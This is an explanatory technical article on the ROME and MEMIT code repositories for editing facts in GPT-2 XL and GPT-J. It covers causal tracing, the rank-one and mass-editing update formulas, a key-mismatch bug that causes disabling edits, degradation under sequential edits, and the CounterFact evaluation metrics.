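# The ROME and MEMIT code repositories for editing facts in language models

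## What the repositories contain and how they trace a fact

ROME and MEMIT are methods for changing the facts a language model outputs by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) inserts one fact at a time, and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) inserts thousands at once. The code is public on GitHub in Kevin Meng's repositories, kmeng01/rome and kmeng01/memit. Meng wrote ROME with David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov, at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion. Arnab Sen Sharma joined them for MEMIT.

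Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) created ROME to test their hypothesis about where a language model stores facts, by rewriting the supposed location. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they present ROME as a tool for understanding storage and say they don't intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. On the project's web page, they give fixing factual errors as a second reason to locate facts, so they had a practical aim from the start, though it was secondary.

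### Facts, tokens and layers

Both repositories represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (LeBron James, plays the sport of, basketball). To check whether a model has the fact, a user writes the first two parts as a prompt, "LeBron James plays the sport of", and looks at what the model predicts next.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("Needle" in "Space Needle" becomes "Need" and "le"). It turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a series of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, so a ten-token prompt produces a grid of 480 hidden states. The model uses the last token's final hidden state, here the one for "of", to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

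Each layer adds two things to a hidden state. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in GPT-style models only from earlier ones: "of" can draw on "James", but "James" cannot draw on "sport". The MLP layer, the feed-forward part, processes each token separately. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ what the MLP layer adds. The MLP layer starts from $x$, a normalised version of the old state plus attention's contribution, and works in two steps:

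$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,x) \qquad\qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands the vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms it, and the second matrix, $W_{proj}$, returns it to its original size. ROME and MEMIT both edit $W_{proj}$.

The model makes its prediction at "of", the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name. Before then, it has to connect "LeBron James" to basketball and carry the result to the end of the prompt. The last subject token, "James", is an obvious candidate for where the connection happens because it is the earliest point at which the whole name is available. Causal tracing can test whether the connection happens there.

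### What a user finds

The rome repository contains:

- two notebooks, causal_trace.ipynb for tracing and rome.ipynb for editing
- a folder of code for ROME itself, and a folder of hyperparameter files with the settings for each method and model
- a baselines folder with the rival methods: fine-tuning with and without a cap on how far weights may move, Knowledge Neurons, Knowledge Editor and MEND
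- evaluate.py, which runs a method over the test data, and summarize.py, which totals the results

To request an edit, the user supplies a prompt template, a subject and a new object. The example in the repository's README, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, changes LeBron James's sport to football. Users can add a new method to the same test runner by writing a settings class and a function that returns the edited model and the original values of the weights it changed. The memit repository has much the same layout. Its README, *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), shows a list of requests instead of a single one, and its sample command evaluates 10,000 edits on GPT-J.

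The rome code supports two models, OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and EleutherAI's GPT-J (6 billion). It uses PyTorch and the HuggingFace library and needs a GPU. There is no official memory figure, but at four bytes per parameter, the weights alone take about 6 GB for GPT-2 XL and 24 GB for GPT-J. Meng and colleagues timed a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL at about two seconds on an NVIDIA A6000, a 48 GB card.

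Development of the rome repository has nearly stopped. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates its creation to 11 February 2022 and its last push to 20 April 2024, and lists it under the MIT licence. In October 2024 the index recorded 569 stars, 120 forks and 23 open issues. On 27 March 2025 RepositoryStats' *kmeng01 / rome* page listed 614 stars, 139 forks, 18 open issues and six open pull requests. It also dated the latest of the main branch's 74 commits to two years earlier, so the 2024 push may not have been new work. The repository has continued to gain stars, reaching 778 by August 2026. The evidence for memit's licence is indirect, since it comes from a user's copy that Ecosyste.ms' *MEMIT* page lists under the MIT licence.

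The rome README is out of date. Its section on the test dataset, CounterFact, still contains only "Details coming soon!" The README also describes a 20-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI as forthcoming, although the ROME paper traces that model. The raw file includes a commented-out passage on collecting the statistics that ROME needs, with a warning that it "is probably wrong". The notebooks and hyperparameter files are a better starting point for newcomers.

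### Three runs of the same prompt

The notebook causal_trace.ipynb demonstrates tracing on sample statements, and a user can adapt it to others. Tracing runs the model on one prompt under three conditions.

1. In the clean run the model processes "LeBron James plays the sport of" as usual. The code saves every hidden state and notes the probability of the correct answer, $\mathbb{P}[o]$.
2. In the corrupted run the code adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and leaves the other tokens alone. The model now has a relation but no usable name, and the probability of "basketball" drops to $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$.
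3. In the restored run the subject is just as noisy, but at one chosen token and layer the code overwrites the hidden state with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream then computes normally from that mixture.

If the answer comes back in the third run, the restored state carried enough of the fact to matter. Two differences put numbers on this:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o] \qquad\qquad \text{IE} = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

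The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) is the part of that drop that restoring one clean state reverses. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a heat map of indirect effects.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), adding noise to "The Space Needle" cuts GPT-J's probability for "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023) reimplements the first trace in the ROME paper with the pyvene library, so readers can compare it with the notebook. Ecosyste.ms' *causal-tracer* package adapts the original code to Llama and similar models.

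### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

The main experiment covers 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completes correctly. Meng and colleagues took templates from CounterFact, let the model continue them, and kept cases where the right object appeared before any other capitalised word. They ran each prompt with ten samples of noise. On average the noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and the paper gives the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

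Two regions of the grid stood out. One lies in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, which is no surprise, since the model reads its answer from there. The other was new: the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15 there had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. (An appendix puts the restored probability at this peak at 15.0%, which implies an effect of only about 6.5 points. The two figures don't agree, though either would leave the early site standing.)

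The team restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately to find out which part of the layer was responsible. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

A further test kept the MLP layers at one token in their corrupted state while restoring a clean hidden state below or among them. Restoring the state no longer helped in the lower layers, but it helped about as much as before in the higher ones. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. A clean state in a low layer therefore seems to work through the MLP layers above it, after which the hidden state already contains the information. This led to the hypothesis, which ROME was then used to test, that middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and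 that attention later copies the result to the last token.

Traces of GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX looked broadly similar but peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token was more prominent than in GPT-2 XL, which fits the simple picture less well.

### Noise, windows and awkward subjects

A user who traces a new statement has to decide how much noise to add. The ROME paper uses three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. At one standard deviation, the total effect nearly vanishes, leaving almost no damage for a restored state to repair. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that even at a noise level just slightly below ROME's, the model can still recover the right completion. A flat heat map may therefore mean only that the noise was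 too weak.

Heavy noise causes a different problem because it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with a milder corruption that replaces the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and, in GPT-2 XL, restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. Noise produced the familiar peak around layer 16, but swapping subjects produced barely any peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

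Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model's processing, as well as deleting the name, comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small must work out who received an object in a sentence about two people. Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap they behaved the same way with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever a matching subject exists, but they don't call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J swapping gave the sharper peaks. Part of the gap between the two methods' results could also come from how much information each removes. The Colosseum is still a famous European landmark, so swapping it in keeps much of the general information about the subject, whereas noise removes it.

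The choice of score also matters, and here the result fits the original claim less well. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. Using noise and measuring probability, as in the ROME paper, they got a ratio of 1.74. When they still used noise but measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one, the ratio fell to 0.77, meaning the middle tokens had the larger effect. With swapped subjects, the last token had the larger effect on both measures (ratios of 4.33 and 1.22).

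Restoring one MLP layer on its own did almost nothing in GPT-2 XL, so Meng and colleagues restored a window of ten neighbouring layers together and plotted the result at the centre. The 6.6 points for MLP layers is therefore a figure for ten layers, and a bright spot at layer 17 of such a map means somewhere from layer 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda found that a window's effect is larger than the sum of its single-layer effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum. The layers in a window may perform a function together that none performs alone, or the window may shut out corrupted information that would otherwise leak back in. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, found similar non-linear effects for pairs of components in GPT-2 small and built a method that searches directly for influential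 sets of components. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first and windows only if those show little, which is a sensible order for a user of the notebook.

For some subjects, the decisive token is not the last one. When GPT-2 XL places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" hardly helps. The first word is also decisive in "Windows Media Player" and "Madame de Montesson". In these examples, which Meng and colleagues published, the early word matters most because it already reveals the answer. But ROME and MEMIT always write at the last subject token, regardless of the trace for the particular fact.

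### Does the trace show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues checked their tracing by using ROME to edit GPT-2 XL at different layers and tokens, one at a time. They measured whether each new fact carried over to rewordings and left similar subjects unchanged. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalization peaked at layer 18. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, changed facts about other subjects, or both. They also fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the late site. The model then completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with Rome, but it still answered "What is the Eiffel Tower?" by describing a symbol of France. The team took these results as confirmation that they knew where facts are stored.

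Hase and colleagues noticed that this compares averages with averages. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best at the layers where its tracing effect is strongest. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each with ROME at each of nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and about zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

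The 94.7% must largely reflect the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer Hase and colleagues tried. ROME's average score on the edited prompt was above 96% at every other layer, which left little variation there for tracing to explain. But they got the same result when they scored rewordings and neighbouring subjects, when they used GPT-2 XL, and when they edited with MEMIT or fine-tuning. They also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, in which layer explained much less (58.5% on average across tasks and methods). Tracing added at most 3.2 points in those tasks, even though there was plenty left to explain. It did comparatively well when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, but they designed that task to resemble tracing, and it has no practical use.

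The measurements are compatible. Averaged over many facts, traces peak in the early-to-middle layers and edits there work well, but the position of a single fact's peak is almost no help in predicting the best layer to edit. The ROME paper conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which would largely explain the second finding. Hase and colleagues offer nearly the same explanation: many layers could store a fact, some happen to, and an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

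Tracing measures where information about the answer is present as the model runs, while editing measures where an intervention can change the answer, so one location can't be inferred from the other. If edits succeed at layers where tracing shows little effect, a successful edit at layer 18 is weak evidence that the fact was there. A user who wants to edit a new model should therefore choose the layer by trying edits at several layers on a sample of facts, not by tracing the fact to be edited.

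The choice of token has stronger support, since Hase and colleagues accept that ROME does better on average at the last subject token. They add that this evidence also consists of averages. Neither paper tests whether the trace of an unusual case like Mitsubishi Electric correctly predicts that the edit should be made at "Mitsubishi".

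## Changing facts with ROME and MEMIT

In a request, such as one to change LeBron James's sport to football, braces in the prompt ("{} plays the sport of") mark where the subject's name goes. The code uses them to find the last subject token, "James", where both methods read and write. The user doesn't have to supply the old object.

ROME turns the request into two vectors and then changes one matrix. It treats $W_{proj}$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s in which a single matrix $W$ stores many pairs of vectors. Multiplying $W$ by a key $k$ returns its value $v$. The key is the vector that enters the matrix at "James" and identifies the subject. The value is the vector that comes out and carries the information the model retrieves about him. An edit keeps the key and gives it a new value.

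### The three steps of a ROME edit

**Finding the key.** The vector at "James" depends partly on the words before the name, so ROME puts short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$, reads the key each time, and takes the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model itself generates the random texts used as prefixes. The main text of the ROME paper mentions 50, but its appendix gives 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. The exact number hardly matters, since Meng and colleagues got the same overall score on CounterFact, 89.2 out of 100, with 20 prefixes and with 60. The score fell to 86.1 with no prefixes.

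**Finding the value.** ROME freezes the weights and substitutes a trial vector $z$ for the MLP layer's output at "James". It then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log \mathbb{P}_z[o_* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\mathbb{P}_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, \mathbb{P}[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

The first term falls as the new object $o_*$, "football", becomes more likely after the prompt $p$. The second penalizes any difference between the model's predictions for $p'$, "LeBron James is a", with and without $z$. This penalty is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where the edit changes what kind of thing the subject is. The penalty doesn't always work. After they changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

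The published settings for this step conflict. The ROME paper gives a weight decay (a penalty that discourages large changes) of 0.0015 and a KL factor $\lambda$ of 100. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues list the ROME code's defaults for GPT-J as a weight decay of 0.5 and a KL factor of 0.0625. Both papers give a learning rate of 0.5 and a maximum of 20 steps. The code's KL factor is 1,600 times smaller than the ROME paper's, so unless the code scales its terms differently, someone who reimplements ROME from the paper alone will run a rather different optimization. The code also counts layers from zero, so its layer 5 for GPT-J is the layer that Hase and colleagues call 6.

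**Inserting the pair.** The optimization has produced a vector $v_*$ but hasn't changed the model. ROME now replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the residual, the difference between the value the user wants and the value the matrix currently gives. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly. The update is called "rank-one" because it is a column vector times a row vector.

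### What C does

Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that training left $W$ as the best least-squares fit between some set of keys $K$ and values $V$, which means that $WKK^T = VK^T$. They look for a new matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible, subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ for that constraint, the condition becomes $\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the original condition and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves

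$$(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update, and putting the result back into the constraint gives $\Lambda$.

$C$ therefore summarizes the keys the layer already handles. Nobody has the real $K$, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys, which they collected from every token, not just names, in Wikipedia articles run through the model. The scale of $C$ doesn't matter because it cancels out of the formula.

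After the edit, the output for any other key $k$ shifts by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of $k_*$ that lie in directions where ordinary keys tend to have large components, so the edit depends on what is unusual about the subject's key. This protects other facts on average, but doesn't guarantee that any particular fact is unaffected. For example, a subject whose key closely resembles LeBron James's will take on part of his new value.

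An invented case in two dimensions makes the arithmetic visible. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $v_* = (3, 1)$. Ordinary keys use the first dimension more than the second. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is 1.25, the residual is $(2, 0)$ and $\Lambda = (1.6, 0)$. The update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the new matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, as it should. A key along the busy dimension, $(1, 0)$, now gives $(1.4, 0)$, a small change. The key $(0, 1)$, along the quiet dimension, gives $(1.6, 1)$ and so bears most of the disturbance. Had the formula ignored $C$, both keys would have shifted by 1, and the average squared disturbance over ordinary keys would have been 5 instead of 3.2.

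### One edit that ruins a model

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, inserted CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one after another. They found that some single ROME edits, which they called disabling edits, suddenly made the model forget the earlier edits, fail at every other task and become impossible to edit further. These edits did just as much damage when made first, on an unedited model, so the earlier edits were not the cause. On average, a disabling edit changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as a normal one. They concluded that this was a fundamental limitation of ROME.

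It turned out to be a mistake in the code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, searched the optimization objective for a reason why some updates were so large, found none, and then compared the formula with the implementation. The code uses two different keys. One is the prefix-averaged key $k_*$, and the other, here $k_o$, comes from the bare prompt with no random text in front:

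$$\Delta_{code} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

The update uses the averaged key for its direction and the bare key in the residual and the denominator. The correction's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Rebuilding ROME* page reproduces, shows the two formulas side by side and lists the files to compare, `compute_u.py` and `compute_v.py`.

When the two keys are similar, the mismatch does little. In the invented case, suppose the bare key is $(1, -0.2)$. The denominator shrinks from 1.25 to 0.05, the residual becomes $(2, 1.2)$, and the update is

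$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 40 \\ 6 & 24 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps $k_*$, the key the edit was meant for, to $(51, 31)$, and it maps $(0, 1)$ to $(40, 25)$. But it still maps the bare key to $(3, 1)$, so the most obvious check, a test on the original prompt, always passes. This is probably why nobody noticed the problem sooner.

Gupta and Baskaran's team fixed the mismatch in two ways. Their r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as the paper intended, and p-ROME uses the bare key throughout. They ran 5,000 CounterFact edits, either separately, each on a fresh model, or sequentially on the same one. The overall scores, which combine success on the edited prompt, success on rewordings and the preservation of similar subjects, were:

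| Test | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, separate edits | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| GPT-J, sequential edits | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |
| GPT-2 XL, separate edits | 89.35 | 89.18 | 87.15 |

The sequential row matters most. The scores depend on which of two objects the model assigns a higher probability to, so a thoroughly broken model scores about 50, and 57.53 is not far above that. For separate edits, the correction helps on GPT-J but not on GPT-2 XL, so averages over separate edits can easily hide the fault.

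The rome repository probably still has the mismatch, since the latest commit on its main branch predates the diagnosis. The copy of ROME in the memit repository is no safer, because the team that discovered disabling edits was using that copy.

### Why it happens to some subjects and not others

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch and asked why most edits don't ruin the model despite it. They compared facts whose edits ruined a model with 1,000 facts whose edits did not. The denominator averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for the rest in GPT-2 XL, and 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J. The numerators differed by at most a factor of about two.

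In almost all the harmful cases, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token in a GPT-style model has no earlier tokens to draw on, and in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its key is very different from those of later tokens. A random prefix moves the subject out of first position, so the averaged key is ordinary while the bare key is not, and the denominator comes close to zero. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral put a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first, and these models did not collapse after the same edits. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2 also has a few harmful cases with subjects that end in a full stop, which remain unexplained.

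The fault is rare per edit. Yang and colleagues used 77 collapse cases in one comparison, and CounterFact has 21,919 records. If 77 is close to the full count for GPT-2 XL, a random sequence would hit a collapse case about every 285 edits. That fits the first team's finding that ROME broke down anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits into a sequence.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse. The most harmful edit had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 69 to 26,085. With consistent keys, the highest perplexity was 71. But for these subjects, the corrected code successfully inserted the new fact in only 5% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, against more than 90% for normal subjects. In the invented case, the correct update likewise maps the bare key $(1, -0.2)$ to $(1.08, -0.2)$, almost the same output as before the edit, because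 the new value is stored under a key that the bare prompt never produces.

Yang and colleagues remedy this by putting a random prefix before the prompt when using the edited model as well. This raised success to 100% in both models, but success on rewordings reached only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. This is awkward because a user can't expect everyone who queries the model to add a prefix.

r-ROME does not stop slow damage either. After 5,000 sequential edits on GPT-J, new facts still held on their own prompts 98% of the time, but the neighbourhood score, which measures whether similar subjects keep their old facts, was 59.5. For separate edits it was 80.6. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines at this scale and that the updates keep growing.

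### MEMIT's compromise

ROME's constraint allows one new pair at a time and demands that it fit exactly. MEMIT drops the demand. It adds the new pairs to the old ones and looks for the matrix that fits all of them with the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_{\hat W}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u} \|\hat W k_i - m_i\|^2$$

The first sum covers the $n$ pairs already in the layer and the second the $u$ new ones. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the new values as the columns of $M_1$, the solution is to add

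$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1$$

to the old matrix $W_0$. $R$ holds the residuals, and $C_0$ plays the part of ROME's $C$. Its scale no longer cancels, because the formula now weighs old keys against new ones. The user has to choose a multiplier for it, 15,000 by default for GPT-J. A larger multiplier protects old facts and weakens new ones. When Meng and colleagues varied it, the overall score peaked at around 10,000.

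For a single fact, the formula reduces to ROME's with 1 added to the denominator. If $C_0 = C$, the denominator in the invented example is 2.25 instead of 1.25, and the edited matrix maps $k_*$ to about $(2.11, 1)$, a little over halfway to the target. In the MEMIT paper's tests with small numbers of edits, ROME did better on rewordings and MEMIT was slightly better at leaving other subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues attribute ROME's advantage to its exact constraint.

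MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, on the reasoning that several small changes do less harm than a large one. For GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, the range where tracing had suggested that MLP layers matter most. It starts at the top, optimizing a change $\delta_i$ to the hidden state at layer 8 that makes the model predict the new object. The code keeps this change below three quarters of the size of the original hidden state. It then works upwards from layer 3. Each layer $l$ receives the remaining change divided by $8 - l + 1$:

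| Layer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the remaining change | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | all |

If every layer hit its target, each would contribute a sixth of the total change. They usually fall short because the fit is a compromise, and changing one layer also alters the input to the next. The code therefore reruns the model after each layer and measures how much of the change remains, so that later layers can make up the shortfall. In Meng and colleagues' tests, editing more layers improved all three parts of the overall score.

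Most of MEMIT's running time goes into finding the target vectors. For 10,000 facts on GPT-J, this took 6.5 hours, and inserting the facts took another 54 minutes. ROME needed 12.3 hours for the same facts. MEMIT's searches for target vectors are independent and could run in parallel, but the released code runs them one at a time. ROME's edits have to run in order because each starts from the weights the last one left. MEMIT assumes that no two requests give the same subject and relation different objects, so the user should remove such contradictions before a run.

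### Long sequences of edits

MEMIT's formula is for adding many facts at once. Someone who keeps a model up to date will have new facts to add every week, and repeated edits with either ROME or MEMIT gradually degrade the model.

In the study that discovered disabling edits, Gupta and colleagues ran four sequences of 1,000 ROME edits. Nearly every new fact was inserted successfully until the model collapsed, but well before then, its neighbourhood score was falling, it was losing some of the facts inserted earlier, and its results on standard language tasks were getting worse. They attributed this gradual loss to the edited layer drifting away from the weights that the rest of the network had trained alongside. The mismatched keys would be expected to cause the sudden collapse, but the gradual loss also appears in r-ROME.

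The MEMIT paper reports that ROME starts to decline much earlier, at 32 edits. Part of the gap may come from what each team measured. Gupta and colleagues' success rate covers the most recent edits, whereas the MEMIT paper scores all the edits once the last has been made, so any forgetting lowers the result.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME, breaking down after roughly 1,400 edits when Gupta and colleagues used it to add 2,000 facts to GPT-J one at a time. The model forgot roughly a third as many of those facts as it had with ROME. GPT-J kept its ability to do other tasks for most of the run, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before its collapse. No single MEMIT edit disabled a fresh model. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. A second reason, from the algebra, is that MEMIT's formula has no denominator that two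 mismatched keys could bring close to zero.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" doesn't test MEMIT with successive batches, which is how most people would use it. It therefore makes sense to collect facts and insert them in one call. For unrelated experiments, the user can restore the original weights before each new edit, since the code returns them along with the edited model.

### Edits work in one direction

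Both methods store a fact under its subject, so editing it doesn't change the reverse statement. Meng and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle as Seattle's iconic landmark. Prompts that start from the Space Needle and prompts that start from Seattle produce different keys, so changing the fact in both directions takes two edits. MEMIT can apply both edits in one batch, but the user has to write both requests.

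The same goes for everything else that should follow from a new fact. A reader commenting on *But is it really in Rome*, an independent investigation of ROME, argues that the task would be underspecified even with a perfect editing tool. The request to make LeBron James a footballer doesn't specify which team he plays for or whether he ever won a basketball title.

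## Scoring an edit with CounterFact and zsRE

Nearly every editing method can make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome". It is harder to make the change also apply when someone asks how to travel to the tower, while the model still places the Louvre in Paris. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues call these properties generalization and specificity, and use them to distinguish knowing a fact from repeating a sentence. The test code in both repositories measures them for the built-in methods and any method a user adds.

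### Running a method and adding a new one

The script experiments/evaluate.py takes a method name, a model name and a settings file. It creates a folder for the run under results/, saves the settings there as params.json, and writes one file per test case (case_0.json, case_1.json and so on). The user then gives summarize.py the method's folder and the run's name to get the overall results. The separate files are worth keeping because an average over thousands of cases can hide a few edits that disable the model.

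The memit version of evaluate.py has an extra option that sets how many facts to insert at once. Another option turns on a cache, presumably for the target vectors, which MEMIT can compute in advance.

To test a new method X, a user follows four steps from *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*:

1. Write a class `XHyperParams`, based on the existing `HyperParams`, that declares the method's settings.
2. Put default values for them in `hparams/X/gpt2-xl.json`.
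3. Write a function `apply_X_to_model` that returns the edited model and a dictionary of the original values of the weights it changed.
4. Add X, with its class and function, to `ALG_DICT`, the method list in evaluate.py.

The dictionary in step 3 lets the runner undo one edit before testing the next. If the function leaves out a matrix it changed, every later case will run on a model that still contains part of an earlier edit.

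### What a CounterFact record contains

Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records asks for one false statement. Meng and colleagues chose false statements because a model is unlikely to have met them in training, so it should start out preferring the true answer. A record that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome would look like this (the wording is illustrative):

| Part | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Requested edit | "{} is located in", with the subject Eiffel Tower, the old object Paris and the new object Rome |
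| Two paraphrases | "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" and one other |
| Ten neighbourhood prompts | "The Louvre is located in", "The Champs-Élysées is in" and others with the answer Paris |
| Ten generation prompts | Openings for the model to continue freely, such as "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" |
| Reference texts | Wikipedia articles about things that really are in Rome |

The facts come from ParaRel, an earlier dataset with several hand-written prompt templates for each relation. One template becomes the requested prompt, and others for the same relation supply the paraphrases. The new object is a weighted random draw from the objects ParaRel lists for that relation so that, for example, one city replaces another.

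For the neighbourhood prompts, Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same true object. They preferred these to random facts because an edit is most likely to disturb facts about similar subjects. They wrote the generation prompts by hand. These prompts raise the fact only indirectly, for example with a question about what is near the tower. A record often repeats a prompt to give the model several tries. The reference texts make up most of the download, at 883 MB compared with 43 MB for the records.

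Real records can be awkwardly worded. One in the MEMIT paper changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender, and its requested prompt is just "Percy Snow, the". Both paraphrases start with an unrelated sentence, one of them about the Indomalayan realm, so they test a change of context as well as wording.

### From probabilities to one score

CounterFact's three main scores compare the probabilities of only two objects, the old one $o^c$ and the new one $o_*$:

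- **Efficacy score (ES):** the share of requested prompts on which $\mathbb{P}[o_*] > \mathbb{P}[o^c]$ after the edit.
- **Paraphrase score (PS):** the same share on the paraphrases.
- **Neighbourhood score (NS):** the share of neighbourhood prompts on which $\mathbb{P}[o^c] > \mathbb{P}[o_*]$, since the old object is still the right answer there.

Each score has a magnitude version (EM, PM and NM), which is the average difference between the two probabilities in percentage points. The overall score $S$ is the harmonic mean of the three shares. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, they are 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4:

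$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{100.0} + \frac{1}{96.4} + \frac{1}{75.4}} = \frac{3}{0.03364} = 89.2$$

An ordinary average would give 90.6, which is hardly different. The harmonic mean is much lower than the ordinary average when one of the three scores is very low. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact scored 100.0, 97.0 and 5.5, which gives an ordinary average of 67.5 but an overall score of 14.9.

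Two other measures use text the edited model writes, and neither counts toward $S$. Fluency is a weighted average of the entropy of two-word and three-word sequences, with three-word sequences counting double. Entropy is high when a text contains many different sequences and zero when it repeats a single one, as in "medicine medicine medicine". Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 626.6 on the published scale. Consistency measures how closely the vocabulary of the model's text about the subject matches that of the reference texts, giving more weight to rarer words. After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model's text about the tower should share words with articles about other things in Rome.

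### The 2022 comparison on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with five other methods:

- **Fine-tuning (FT)** trains $W_{proj}$ in one layer until the model predicts the new object.
- **Constrained fine-tuning (FT+L)** does the same but caps how far any weight may move.
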